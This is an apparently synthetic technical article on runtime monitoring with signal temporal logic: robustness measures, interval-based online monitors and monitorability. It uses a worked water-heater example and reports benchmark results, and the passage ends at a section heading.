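# Runtime monitoring of actuator trajectories with signal temporal logic

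## Signals, timed rules and the measure of how well a rule is met

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about how continuous physical quantities may behave over time. These quantities include the flow through a valve, the torque of a motor and the rate at which a pump delivers insulin. The rules concern order and timing. For example, if the flow drops too low, the heater must switch off within three seconds. A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that checks such rules while a machine is running, so that it can raise an alarm early enough for an operator or a backup controller to act.

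The simplest protection against a dangerous command is a limit on its value. A controller that caps a heater at 3 kW rejects a request for 4 kW and accepts one for 2 kW, and it needs only the request and the cap to do so. But many commands are dangerous only in some circumstances. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) studies typed commands to industrial controllers. One of its examples is "Switch the heater on" for a mixing tank, which is safe with the tank at 40 °C and unsafe at 92 °C. Taukoor and colleagues proved that no check of the command text alone can be right in both states. The text is the same both times, so a fixed check gives the same answer twice and is wrong once, while a check that answers at random gets one of the two right on average. A more sophisticated check of the same text has the same limit. They also tested four language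 models on 15 such pairs of cases. None of the four could reliably tell the two cases apart without the state of the machine. When the models were given the state, the best got 13 pairs right and the worst got none.

Factories use interlocks, rules that block a command while the machine is in the wrong state. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents that act in the physical world, distinguishes three kinds of hazard. An agent can enter a forbidden state (a blade spins while a hand is inside), act in a dangerous order (open a pressure cooker before releasing the pressure) or miss a time window (leave the stove on too long). An interlock that checks only present values can cover forbidden states, but checking order and deadlines requires a record of past events and a clock. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), a survey by Bartocci, Deshmukh and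 colleagues, observes that catastrophes often follow a longer pattern, such as a rise in engine temperature after which nobody turns on the cooling. Every reading in such a pattern can be within its own range.

### The language

A signal is a quantity that varies over time, represented mathematically as a function from time to real numbers. A monitor has only samples of the signal, recorded in a trace that lists time stamps and the value at each. The values between samples have to be assumed. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, hold each value constant until the next sample. An actuator is a device that turns commands into physical effects, such as a valve, a motor or a heating element. An actuator trajectory is the record over time of the commands a controller sends to its actuators and of the physical quantities those actuators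 drive.

The smallest part of an STL rule is a predicate, an inequality on signal values at one instant, such as "the flow is below 0.2 litres per second". A predicate may combine several signals in one formula. The Boolean operators "not", "and", "or" and "if … then" join predicates into larger statements, which still concern a single instant. Time enters through three operators, each with an interval [a,b] that counts seconds from the moment of evaluation:

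- always[a,b] φ: the statement φ holds at every instant between a and b seconds ahead;
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at one or more instants in that interval;
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ comes true at some instant in that interval, and φ holds up to then.

These operators are enough for the hazards in *SafeMind*. "Always not (blade spinning and hand inside)" excludes the forbidden state. "Lid closed until pressure released" fixes the order and requires that the release happens. "Eventually[0,2] stove off" sets the deadline. Operators can nest, and the nested form "always, if a request comes, then eventually a response follows" recurs throughout the field. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists it among the standard patterns for robot tasks, and Deshmukh and colleagues describe its timed version as a common way to express a causal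 relation between two signals.

Each of the three operators has a counterpart for the past: "historically" for always, "once" for eventually and "since" for until. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that generates monitors from STL rules. Yamaguchi and colleagues consider the past operators better suited to monitoring, because a past-time rule depends only on values already received. The library can also translate a rule about the bounded future into one about the past. "If the flow is below 0.2, then the power falls below 0.5 within three seconds" becomes "if the flow was below 0.2 exactly three seconds ago, then the power has been below 0.5 at some time since". The translated rule gives the same verdict on each moment, but three seconds after it. The next section covers robustness intervals, which can often show whether a rule is met before all its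 data has arrived.

STL descends from linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into system design to specify the behaviour of programs. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, trace this development through three features of LTL: time is a sequence of steps without durations, the states are discrete, and the answer is yes or no. In LTL, "eventually" sets no limit on the wait, which Bartocci and colleagues note may be unacceptable to clients. Metric temporal logic (MTL) and a restricted form of it, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), replaced the steps with real time and put intervals on the operators, but their basic statements were still propositions that are either true or false.

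Maler and Ničković (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, supplied the link to physical quantities by adding to a bounded subset of MITL a mapping from continuous values to propositions, as the predicates above do. Their prototype automatically built a monitor from each formula, and they ran these monitors on traces from the simulation package Simulink. In a later account, Maler and Ničković give an example of a rule this allows, in which the absolute value of a signal must stay below 6 at all times and, whenever a trigger fires, must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. A range check can enforce the limit of 6, but not the rest of the rule, which describes how the signal must settle.

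This added expressive power makes verification harder. Verification means proving that a system will satisfy a rule in all its possible behaviours, and Tumova and colleagues note that for STL this is in general undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every such question. Checking one trace is far easier. The standard algorithms that Bartocci and colleagues describe for complete traces take time proportional to the number of samples. This difference is a major reason to monitor machines as they run.

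STL predicates apply to one instant at a time, so a rule cannot store a value and compare a later one with it. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signal that must return, within ten time steps of a disturbance, to whatever value it had before, and uses a richer logic for such rules. Donzé and Maler handled a simpler case by letting predicates in their software refer to a signal at a fixed shift in time. A natural rule for actuators is a cap on how fast the power may rise, which in STL requires either such a shift or a separate signal that carries the rate of change.

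### Robustness

A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, show two signals that both satisfy the rule "after a drop below −10, rise above 10 within 2 time units". One passes the thresholds by a wide margin, while the other barely reaches them and fails when a little random noise is added. Robustness is a number that is positive when a signal satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it, and its size is the margin. Yamaguchi and colleagues give an example in which a controller's output must always stay at or below 1.1. One response has robustness +0.048 because its peak is 0.048 below the threshold, and another has −0.198 because its peak is 0.198 above it.

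For longer rules, the calculation starts with the margin of each predicate and combines the margins according to the operators, innermost first. In the table, ρ stands for robustness.

| Formula | Holds at time t when | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| predicate f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) is at least 0 at t | the value of f(x) at t |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
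| φ or ψ | one or both hold at t | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| if φ then ψ | φ fails or ψ holds at t | the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every instant from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ) over those instants |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some instant from t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ) over those instants |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ holds from t up to t′ | for each t′, the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the lowest ρ(φ) before t′; then the maximum over all t′ |

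Researchers have since proposed many other measures, but this one remains the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

The sign of the measure shows whether the rule is met, because each step in the table preserves the match between sign and truth. The smaller of two numbers is positive exactly when both are, which matches "and". The larger is positive when at least one is, which matches "or". A change of sign matches "not". "Always" is an "and" over many instants, and "eventually" is an "or" over them. So if every predicate has the right sign, the whole rule does too.

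A margin of zero, unlike other values, does not show whether a rule is met. Fainekos and Pappas point out that a value exactly on a threshold has margin zero whether or not the threshold itself counts as safe. Deshmukh and colleagues count zero as satisfaction, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* treats it as inconclusive. A monitor that must err on the safe side can raise its alarm at zero.

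### A worked example: the water heater

Consider a heater that warms water as it flows through a pipe. The flow q may lie anywhere from 0 to 1 litre per second and the heater power P anywhere from 0 to 3 kW. With too little flow, the heat has nowhere to go. The rule therefore reads: at all times from 0 to 10 seconds, if q is below 0.2, then P falls below 0.5 within 3 seconds. In symbols,

always[0,10] ( if q < 0.2 then eventually[0,3] P < 0.5 ).

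A sensor samples both signals once a second. The flow is 0.6 except at t = 4, when it dips to 0.1. The power is 2 up to t = 5, then 1.5 at t = 6 and 1.0 from t = 7 on. Someone has evidently begun to turn the heater down, but too slowly.

| t (s) | q (L/s) | P (kW) | Flow margin, q − 0.2 | Best power margin, 0.5 − P, from t to t+3 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
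| 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |

The value of "if … then" is the larger of two margins, which are how far the flow was from triggering the condition and how close the power came to meeting the requirement. "Always" then takes the smallest value in the last column, −0.1, so the rule fails even though every flow and power setting is well inside its own range. An interlock that forbade low flow together with high power would have caught this dip, but it would also have tripped on dips that the rule permits, in which the heater shuts down a second or two later.

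### What the size of the number guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that when a signal's robustness is not zero, any other signal that always differs from it by less than the absolute value of the robustness gets the same verdict. Donzé and Maler restate the result in terms of the predicates' margins, which suits a trace with several signals. In the heater example, the rule still fails if errors shift the flow by less than 0.1 L/s and the power by less than 0.1 kW, however the errors vary from second to second. The bound is tight here, because with a flow of 0.2 L/s at t = 4 the condition "below 0.2" would not have applied and the rule would have held.

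This makes robustness useful with imperfect sensors. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves a related property, Lipschitz continuity, which means that a disturbance changes the robustness by at most a fixed factor times the disturbance's size. The factor depends on the predicates and the structure of the formula. For the heater rule it is 1, so an error of 0.05 in the readings changes the robustness by at most 0.05.

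Fainekos and Pappas derived conditions under which a verdict on samples also holds for the continuous signal. The main one is that the signal cannot change by more than the robustness between two consecutive samples; others restrict the sampling times and the intervals in the rule. The heater's flow has a margin of 0.4 L/s outside the dip. If the valve can lower the flow by more than that and restore it within a second, the flow could drop too low and recover between samples, and the trace would not show it.

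The calculated margin is never larger than the true one, but it can be smaller. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 under the rule "always between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1". The two ranges together cover −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 without breaking the rule. But each range alone leaves a margin of 1, so the calculated margin is also 1. Their more extreme example is the rule "always at least 0, or at most 0", which no signal can break, yet its robustness is zero when the signal is at 0. Such gaps come from "or" and from the operators that work like it, "eventually" and "until". When a signal satisfies a rule made up only of "and" and "always", the calculated margin is exact. The heater rule contains both "if … then" and "eventually", so a small positive value does not necessarily mean that the signal came close to breaking the rule.

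### Litres per second against kilowatts

The heater's robustness of −0.1 came from the flow. The power missed its target by 0.5 kW, but that figure does not appear in the result because the calculation compared −0.1 L/s with −0.5 kW and kept the larger number. This comparison has no physical meaning. If an engineer records the flow in millilitres per second, the flow margin becomes −100, the power margin stays at −0.5, and the robustness of the same ten seconds becomes −0.5. Changing the units can therefore change the size of the robustness and which signal it describes, but not its sign.

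Chalupa and colleagues trace this weakness to the standard definition of robustness for STL. The weakness affects "and" as much as "or". *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes a robot whose position, on a scale of 0 to 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery, on a scale of 0 to 100, must exceed 30. At position 6 the robustness is 1 for every whole-number battery level from 31 to 100, so a battery barely above the minimum gets the same value as a full one.

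The usual remedy is to divide each margin by the operating range of its signal. Each signal needs its own range. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) describes a rule on speed and engine revolutions in which a common range, set by the much larger revolution figures, shrinks a robustness of 45 to about 0.02. That value suggests a near miss, although the speed was very far from breaking the rule. The paper proposes deriving the range from the parts of the rule itself.

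For the heater, scaling each signal by its own range gives −0.1 for the flow and about −0.17 for the power. These values have no units, but the result still comes from the flow, so scaling does not solve the problem here. Robustness measures the smallest change that would reverse the verdict, which in this case is a little more water at t = 4, so that the heater never has to respond. It does not measure how badly the heater responded.

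Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with a rule that a request must receive a grant within five time units. In one of their traces the grant falls short by 2, yet the robustness is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is to weaken the request until it no longer counts as one. Their library supports a variant of STL in which the engineer marks each signal as an input or an output. Output robustness then holds the inputs fixed and measures only the outputs, which gives −2. With flow as the input and power as the output, the heater's output robustness is −0.5 kW, which is its actual shortfall. Output robustness also shows when a rule is met only because its condition never arose. Had the flow stayed at 0.6, the ordinary robustness would have been +0.4 even with the heater at 2 kW throughout, while the output robustness would have been infinite because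 the rule required nothing of the heater. However, the engineer must judge which signals the system is responsible for, and neither signal is clearly an input if one controller sets both the valve and the heater.

### Margins in time

The measure described so far, called space robustness, concerns a signal's values and hardly reflects their timing. Donzé and Maler, who named it, compare three signals that must each be positive at some moment before a deadline. One is positive for most of the interval, one has a single short spike, and one turns positive just before the deadline. All three reach the same peak and so have the same space robustness, but a slight delay would make the last one fail.

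Time robustness measures how far the moments at which predicates change between true and false can shift before the verdict changes. At each instant, a predicate gets two numbers, one for how long it has had its present truth value and one for how long it will keep it. Both are positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The same minimum and maximum rules then combine these numbers into two values for the whole formula. One value gives a guaranteed bound on how much later the events could come without changing the verdict, and the other gives the bound on how much earlier they could come.

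The demand on the heater, evaluated by itself at t = 4, is "power below 0.5 within 3 seconds". If the power drops to 0.4 at t = 8, one second late, the space robustness of the demand is −0.5, the same as if the power had never dropped below 1.0. The time robustness for earlier events is −1 second, and its magnitude grows the longer the heater stays on. Time robustness is often more informative for rules about deadlines, but it has been used less. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, which applied the idea to control design in 2022, describes Donzé and Maler's proposal as an initial attempt whose properties still needed analysis.

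### Violation and hazard

A negative robustness value means that a trace violates the written rule. A hazard is a physical state from which harm can follow, though some definitions are stricter. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses "hazardous situation" only for a state in which a person is exposed to a hazard, and counts a command as safe only if no state in the sequence it triggers is a hazardous situation. Under either definition, a violation can occur before the hazard, at the same time, afterwards, or without any hazard.

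The rule can fail when there is no hazard, or well before one. In the example, the flow is low for one second. Water passing a 2 kW heater at 0.1 L/s warms by about 5 °C, which is harmless, and the flow is back to normal a second later, so the alarm is false. If a jammed valve instead stops the flow while the heater stays at 2 kW, and the heater holds half a litre, the standing water warms by nearly 1 °C a second and goes from 20 °C to boiling in under a minute and a half. The rule fails three seconds after the flow stops, so the lead time from the alarm to the hazard is about 80 seconds.

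The robustness differs little between the two cases. It is −0.1 for the harmless dip and −0.2 for the jammed valve. It cannot fall below −0.2, however long the heater runs, because the flow cannot drop below zero. An operator who ranked alarms by robustness would learn very little about how dangerous each one is.

A rule on the physical result is more closely tied to the harm. The brief dip would satisfy "Always, water temperature below 60 °C", and the jammed valve would violate it. But the violation would come only after about 42 seconds, which leaves about half the warning time that the rule on flow and power gives. The temperature rule also needs a sensor inside the heater, because a thermometer further down the pipe can't detect the heating of water that isn't flowing. The rule on flow and power needs no thermometer, but it relies on the engineer's belief that low flow followed by three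 seconds of heating is worth an alarm, which led to the false alarm above.

It also matters whether P is the power the controller requested or the power the heater drew. If a relay sticks, the requested power can fall to zero on time while the element keeps heating, and a rule that uses only requested power would appear to be met by a wide margin. Measured power would reveal the fault. Neither signal shows the temperature the water will reach, so to warn of that temperature in advance, a monitor needs a forecast from a model of the machine or from past data.

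## Engine tests and student robots: judging a rule before all the data is in

The robustness calculation needs the whole signal. The heater rule covers 10 seconds of flow, and the last of those seconds can require 3 more seconds of power readings, so the calculation cannot finish before t = 13. These 13 seconds are the rule's horizon, the span of data needed to calculate its robustness. An online monitor, which evaluates a rule as each new sample arrives, can wait for the horizon to pass, as RTAMT, the library by Yamaguchi and colleagues, does. But the heater had already missed its deadline at t = 7, and nothing in the remaining six seconds could change the verdict.

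Deshmukh and colleagues designed a monitor that detects such moments. They meant it for controllers built into machines, which often have too little memory to store a whole trace, and for engineers who run simulations lasting hours and would like to stop each one as soon as its outcome is certain.

### The robustness interval

From the samples received so far, the signals can continue in any way that stays within their ranges, and each continuation gives the completed trace a robustness value. The robustness interval runs from the lowest of these values to the highest. If its upper end is negative, every continuation violates the rule, and if its lower end is positive, every continuation satisfies it. If zero lies between the two ends, the outcome depends on the samples still to come.

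The monitor gives each unseen reading the full range of margins that its predicate can take, because it cannot try infinitely many continuations. It then applies the usual minimum and maximum rules separately to the lower ends and the upper ends. For "not", it changes the signs of the ends and swaps them. Deshmukh and colleagues state that this yields the exact interval, but the interval can be too wide when a rule uses the same unseen reading twice. This can delay a verdict but cannot make it wrong. For example, if the rule is "x is at least 0, or at most 0" and x lies between −1 and 1, the calculation gives −1 to 1, although the true robustness is never below 0.

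For the heater, an unseen flow reading can contribute a margin from −0.2 to 0.8, and an unseen power reading can contribute a margin from −2.5 to 0.5.

| Data received up to | Value of the rule's inner part at t = 4 | Interval for the whole rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 to 2 | −0.2 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.5 | open |
| t = 3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.4 | open |
| t = 4 to 6 | −0.1 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.4 | open |
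| t = 7 to 9 | −0.1 | −0.2 to −0.1 | violated |
| t = 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | violated |

The dip in flow at t = 4 does not change the interval for the whole rule, because the heater still has three seconds to respond. At t = 7 that time runs out with the power at 1.0 kW, and the upper end falls from 0.4 to −0.1. The lower end stays at −0.2 until t = 10, since the flow could still stop altogether. The interval then closes to a single number, three seconds before the horizon ends, because every flow reading is in and the remaining power readings cannot lower the result.

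### Updating the interval sample by sample

A monitor could redo this calculation from the beginning at every sample, but it would have to store the whole signal and repeat nearly all of its work. The algorithm of Deshmukh and colleagues instead keeps intermediate results in a syntax tree, a diagram of the formula with one node for each operator and predicate. In the heater's tree, "always" is at the root and "if … then" is below it. One branch of "if … then" is the flow predicate, and the other is "eventually" with the power predicate beneath it.

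Each node has its own horizon, the stretch of time over which its values can affect the answer. The root matters only at time 0. The "if … then" node, the flow predicate and "eventually" matter from 0 to 10 seconds. The power predicate matters from 0 to 13 seconds, because "eventually" depends on its values up to 3 seconds later. The monitor ignores readings outside a node's horizon.

The monitor stores a worklist at each node, a queue with one interval for each relevant time. When a sample arrives, the monitor replaces the interval at the matching predicate with the measured margin. It then moves up the tree and recalculates a node only if something below it has changed. "Always" and "eventually" take the most computation, because their minimum or maximum covers a window that slides along the signal.

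An algorithm by Lemire keeps the amount of computation small. To find a sliding maximum, the monitor holds a short list of candidates in descending order. When a new value arrives, the monitor deletes every candidate that is no larger, because those candidates will leave the window sooner and can never be the maximum again. The first candidate on the list is the current maximum, and it drops out when the window has passed it. The heater's power margins after the dip are −1.5, −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, so each new value replaces the one before and the list never holds more than one entry. Every sample enters the list once and leaves it once, so the average work per sample does not grow with the length of the window. The monitor needs two such lists at each node, one for the lower ends and one for the upper ends.

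### Rules without an end

Most machines have no scheduled end time, and their rules begin with an "always" that has no time limit. Such a rule has an infinite horizon, which would make the worklists grow forever. Deshmukh and colleagues proved that a fixed amount of memory is enough for several common forms of these rules. In the table, φ and ψ are single predicates.

| Rule | What the monitor stores | Value after a new sample |
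|---|---|---|
| always φ | lowest margin of φ so far | the smaller of the stored value and the new margin |
| φ until ψ | lowest margin of φ so far, and best value of the rule so far | the larger of the old best value and the value reached with the new sample |
| always (φ or eventually ψ) | one value | first the smaller of the stored value and the new margin of φ, then the larger of that and the new margin of ψ |
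| always eventually φ | nothing | the new margin of φ |

Mirror-image forms, such as "eventually φ", work the same way with minimum and maximum swapped. The result extends to rules in which φ and ψ have their own time limits, provided there is a known minimum time between samples. The memory required is then proportional to the number of samples in the longest window. Monitoring a heater rule that applies forever but keeps its three-second deadline therefore requires storing the lowest settled value so far and the last few samples.

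The values for the last two forms in the table are easy to misread. The third form is the heater rule without its deadline, so it requires only that the power eventually fall whenever the flow is low. After the dip its value is −0.1, but if the power drops to 0.4 kW an hour later, the value becomes +0.1. The negative value is calculated as if the record had ended at that moment, so it does not show that the rule was broken. No finite record could show that, because the heater might still turn down after the record ends.

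Computer scientists call a rule monitorable if a monitor can settle it from a finite record. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, worked out when this is possible for metric temporal logic and two more expressive logics. They study sequences of time-stamped events instead of continuous signals, but the same argument about finite records applies. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant" is not monitorable, since a later grant can overturn any verdict of violation and a later request can overturn any verdict of satisfaction. If the grant must come within five time units of the request, a monitor can detect every violation, but it still can't confirm that the rule holds forever.

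The paper's general result depends on the operators that have no time limit. If these are all "always" operators, a monitor can detect every violation. If they are all "eventually" operators, it can confirm every satisfaction. If every operator has a time limit, it can do both, however deeply the operators are nested. Negations have to be counted, because an "always" under a single "not" behaves as an "eventually". Rules that mix the two unlimited kinds have no such guarantee. One of the paper's examples requires every event c to be followed within two to five time units by an event b, and that b to be followed eventually by another c. A monitor can detect a missing b. If b arrives but c never returns, the rule is broken, but no finite record can prove this because c could still occur after the record ends.

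Whether that last rule counts as monitorable depends on the definition. Amara and colleagues require that a monitor detect all violations or all satisfactions. Under an older definition by Pnueli and Zaks, a verdict need only remain possible after any finite record, and the rule meets this condition. The stricter definition is more useful for a safety alarm, because a rule can meet the weaker one even if some of its violations are never detected.

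Giving every "eventually" a deadline solves the logical problem, but the deadline also determines when the alarm comes. In *MSTLO*, Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026) leave operators without a time limit out of their monitoring library and advise that a sufficiently large limit is enough in practice. With a limit of 100 seconds, the heater with the jammed valve would boil about 16 seconds before the alarm.

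### The diesel engine and the student robots

Deshmukh and colleagues tried their monitor on two sets of simulations. The first used an industrial model of the air path in a prototype diesel engine, with more than 3,000 blocks and more than 20 lookup tables. The model ran about five times slower than the real engine. The team chose two rules after discussions with the control designers. The overshoot rule requires a signal x to stay below c during a set period. The settling rule requires x to return to a small region within d seconds if its size exceeds a threshold. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of five settings of the thresholds and times.

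| Rule and setting | Runs stopped early | Hours without online monitor | Hours with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot, first | 801 | 33.4 | 26.2 |
| Overshoot, second | 239 | 33.4 | 30.6 |
| Overshoot, third | 0 | 33.4 | 33.4 |
| Settling, first | 595 | 33.4 | 27.0 |
| Settling, second | 417 | 33.4 | 30.6 |

The team chose the times in the third overshoot setting to test the monitor's overhead. The monitor had to process every trace to the end, which added about three minutes to more than 33 hours. The best setting stopped four out of five runs early but saved only 22% of the time. A full run took about two minutes of computing, and each stopped run saved about 32 seconds on average, so the typical verdict came when nearly three quarters of the run was over. Not all of these stops were violations, because the monitor also ended a run once the run's robustness could no longer change. The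 actual thresholds are proprietary, so the results do not show how close any violation was to damaging an engine.

The second set came from CPSGrader, an automatic grader for an online course. Students write control programs for a simulated robot, and the grader looks for typical faults, each described by an STL rule. One rule is satisfied if the left or right bumper stays pressed for 5 seconds, starting at any moment in the first 60 seconds. A program that satisfies this rule has a fault, so here the fault is confirmed when the lower end of the interval rises above zero. The student then gets feedback without waiting for the rest of the simulation.

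On nine such tests, with roughly 1,450 to 1,780 traces each, the monitor saved up to 24% of simulation time. The saving exceeded 10% on four tests and was one minute out of 395 on a hill-climbing test. On eight of the nine, the stored worklists made monitoring about 40 to 80 times faster than recalculating everything at each sample. On the ninth, they made it about 13 times faster, and monitoring took 25 minutes to save 6 minutes of simulation.

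### The price of an interval

A monitor in a working machine must finish processing each sample before the next one arrives. Thomsen and colleagues measured the processing time of their library MSTLO, which is written in Rust and offers four kinds of output. Two wait for the full horizon, one to give a yes or no and the other a robustness value. A third, called eager, gives a yes or no as soon as the data allow. The fourth gives robustness intervals. They tested the library on a fast laptop, using a wave of 20,000 samples, one per second. The table gives average times in microseconds per sample.

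| Rule | MSTLO, delayed robustness | MSTLO, eager yes/no | MSTLO, interval | RTAMT, delayed robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For 1,000 s: if x > 0.5, then x < 0 within 100 s | 0.29 | 0.27 | 469 | 4.8 |
| x < 0.5 until x < 0, within 1,000 s | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2,730 | 218 |

For the same kind of output, MSTLO was 10 to 13 times faster than RTAMT on most rules and about 50 times faster on the "until" rule, even when called from Python. RTAMT's other mode, which treats time as continuous, was 90 to 440 times slower than MSTLO. Thomsen and colleagues note that RTAMT's heavier use of Python probably explains part of the gap. They also compare the designs of two other tools. Breach computes robustness intervals, but only for a fixed starting point, and it re-evaluates the whole accumulated signal at each step. Banquo, another Rust tool, works only on complete recordings.

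Intervals take by far the longest to compute. On the first rule they took over 1,600 times as long as delayed robustness in the same library. Lemire's method saves work by discarding values that can no longer matter, but intervals often overlap, so MSTLO can discard few of them and has to search the whole store. The time per sample then grows in proportion to the window length for "always" and to its square for "until". A delay of 2.7 milliseconds wouldn't matter for a heater sampled once a second, but a motor controller that takes 1,000 samples a second has only one millisecond for each, usually on a much slower processor.

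An engineer who needs only an alarm can skip computing the interval. For rules like the heater's, the eager output turns to "violated" at the same sample where the interval's upper end becomes negative, because both follow from the same readings. The interval also gives the margin, which is useful for ranking test runs or watching a trend.

### After the first violation

As data arrive, the set of possible continuations gets smaller, so the interval can only shrink. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can hide recoveries and later violations. Its example requires a vehicle's speed to stay below 10 for 100 time units. The speed passes 10 at time 20 and reaches 15 at time 30, and the upper end of the interval falls permanently to −5. The speed returns below 10 at time 35 and exceeds it again from 40 to 45, but the interval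 shows neither the recovery nor the second violation. This does little harm in a simulation that ends at the first violation, but the operator of a vehicle that keeps driving needs to know about the second.

Some earlier monitors restart after a violation. Zhang and colleagues say the best of these separates the two episodes, but it does not show the speed falling while the rule is broken, or how far it is from breaking the rule again. Their method checks at each instant whether the newest reading is among the causes of a violation. One version outputs yes or no, and the other outputs a number called the causation distance, which measures how far the newest reading is from being a cause and is negative when it is one.

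For the speed rule, this distance is 10 minus the current speed. It is more informative for the heater. At t = 7 the distance is −0.1, because the power reading at that moment confirms the missed deadline. At t = 8 it returns to +0.4, because the flow has been normal since t = 5 and the heater no longer has to respond. With a jammed valve, it would stay at −0.2 for as long as the rule applied. The harmless dip is therefore easy to tell from the dangerous fault one second after the alarm, even though their robustness values differ by only 0.1.

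The change loses no information, because the upper end of the ordinary interval equals the lowest causation distance so far. This also means that the first alarm comes no earlier. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a Toyota fuel-control model and an automatic transmission. In one fuel-control trace, the ordinary monitor reported only the first of five violations, while the causation monitors showed them all. The numerical version took between 15 and 81 milliseconds per trace, at most about twice as long as the ordinary monitor, in runs that lasted about a second in total. Zhang, An and colleagues later turned the method into a dedicated tool in *CauMon*.

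### Early verdict and early warning

In the speed example, the alarm comes at time 20, when the speed passes the limit, and no monitor of this kind could raise it sooner. At a speed of 9.9, the vehicle might never go any faster, so the upper end of the interval is still positive. For any rule of the form "always x below c", a monitor that makes no assumption about the future can report a violation only when x reaches c. If harm can follow once x reaches c, the lead time is zero. The engine tests stopped before the end of the run, but no earlier than the overshoot.

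With the jammed valve, the heater alarm comes well before the water boils because of the rule the engineer chose. A monitor that waits for the full horizon can raise the alarm just as early here. On a running machine, it would check the inner part of the rule every second and produce its result for t = 4 at t = 7, exactly when the interval turns negative. No monitor can confirm that a deadline has been missed until the deadline passes. Thomsen and colleagues simulated an incubator whose lid opens, under a rule that gives the temperature 360 seconds to recover after it falls too low. A monitor of that rule cannot report the open lid until those six minutes are over.

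Early verdicts save time when a trigger starts a period in which a condition must hold. Suppose that after a valve closes, the pressure must remain below 5 bar for ten seconds. If it passes 5 bar after two seconds, an eager or interval monitor reports the violation at once, and a delayed one reports it eight seconds later.

The simplest way to get a warning is to tighten the threshold. Yamaguchi and colleagues' two controller responses have a limit of 1.1 and peak at 1.052 and 1.298. Lowering the threshold to 1.05 triggers an alarm for the second response before it reaches the limit, but it also triggers one for the first, which never exceeds the limit. A threshold of 1.06 would separate these two cases, but the next response might peak at 1.07 and cause another false alarm. Raising the alarm when the robustness falls below 0.05, instead of below zero, has the same effect as lowering the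 threshold by 0.05.

The time gained by lowering a threshold is the size of the reduction divided by the rate at which the signal rises. If the heater's temperature limit drops from 60 °C to 50 °C, standing water heated at 2 kW sets off the alarm about 10 seconds sooner, but at 3 kW the gain is only 7 seconds, so the lower limit gives less extra warning when the danger develops faster. It also causes an alarm every day in a household that likes its water at 55 °C. Shortening a deadline likewise gives earlier alarms but more false ones. If the heater had two seconds to respond instead of three, its alarm would sound at t = 6 instead of t = 7, but every shutdown that takes between two and three seconds would cause a false alarm.

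A fixed threshold doesn't account for where the signal is heading. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness*, describe a drone that must reach 600 feet within five minutes of a take-off command. With one minute left, a drone 10 feet short is less worrying than one 100 feet short, but whether either will make it depends on how fast it can climb. The climb rate varies with the air and the payload, so a threshold set in advance would have to be very cautious. Their monitor therefore takes a forecast that extends to the rule's horizon, appends it to the readings so far and computes the robustness of the combined signal. The user chooses the forecasting method.

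Deshmukh and colleagues object that, in general, nobody can formally trust a value based on such a prediction while data are missing. Their interval avoids this problem by allowing for every continuation, including many the machine could never produce. Suppose the heater can reduce its power by at most 0.5 kW per second. At t = 5 it still draws 2 kW, so it cannot get below 1 kW by t = 7, and the violation is already unavoidable. The interval at t = 5 still runs from −0.2 to 0.4 because it includes futures in which the power drops to zero within a second.

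## Systems with a known model: raising the alarm when violation becomes unavoidable

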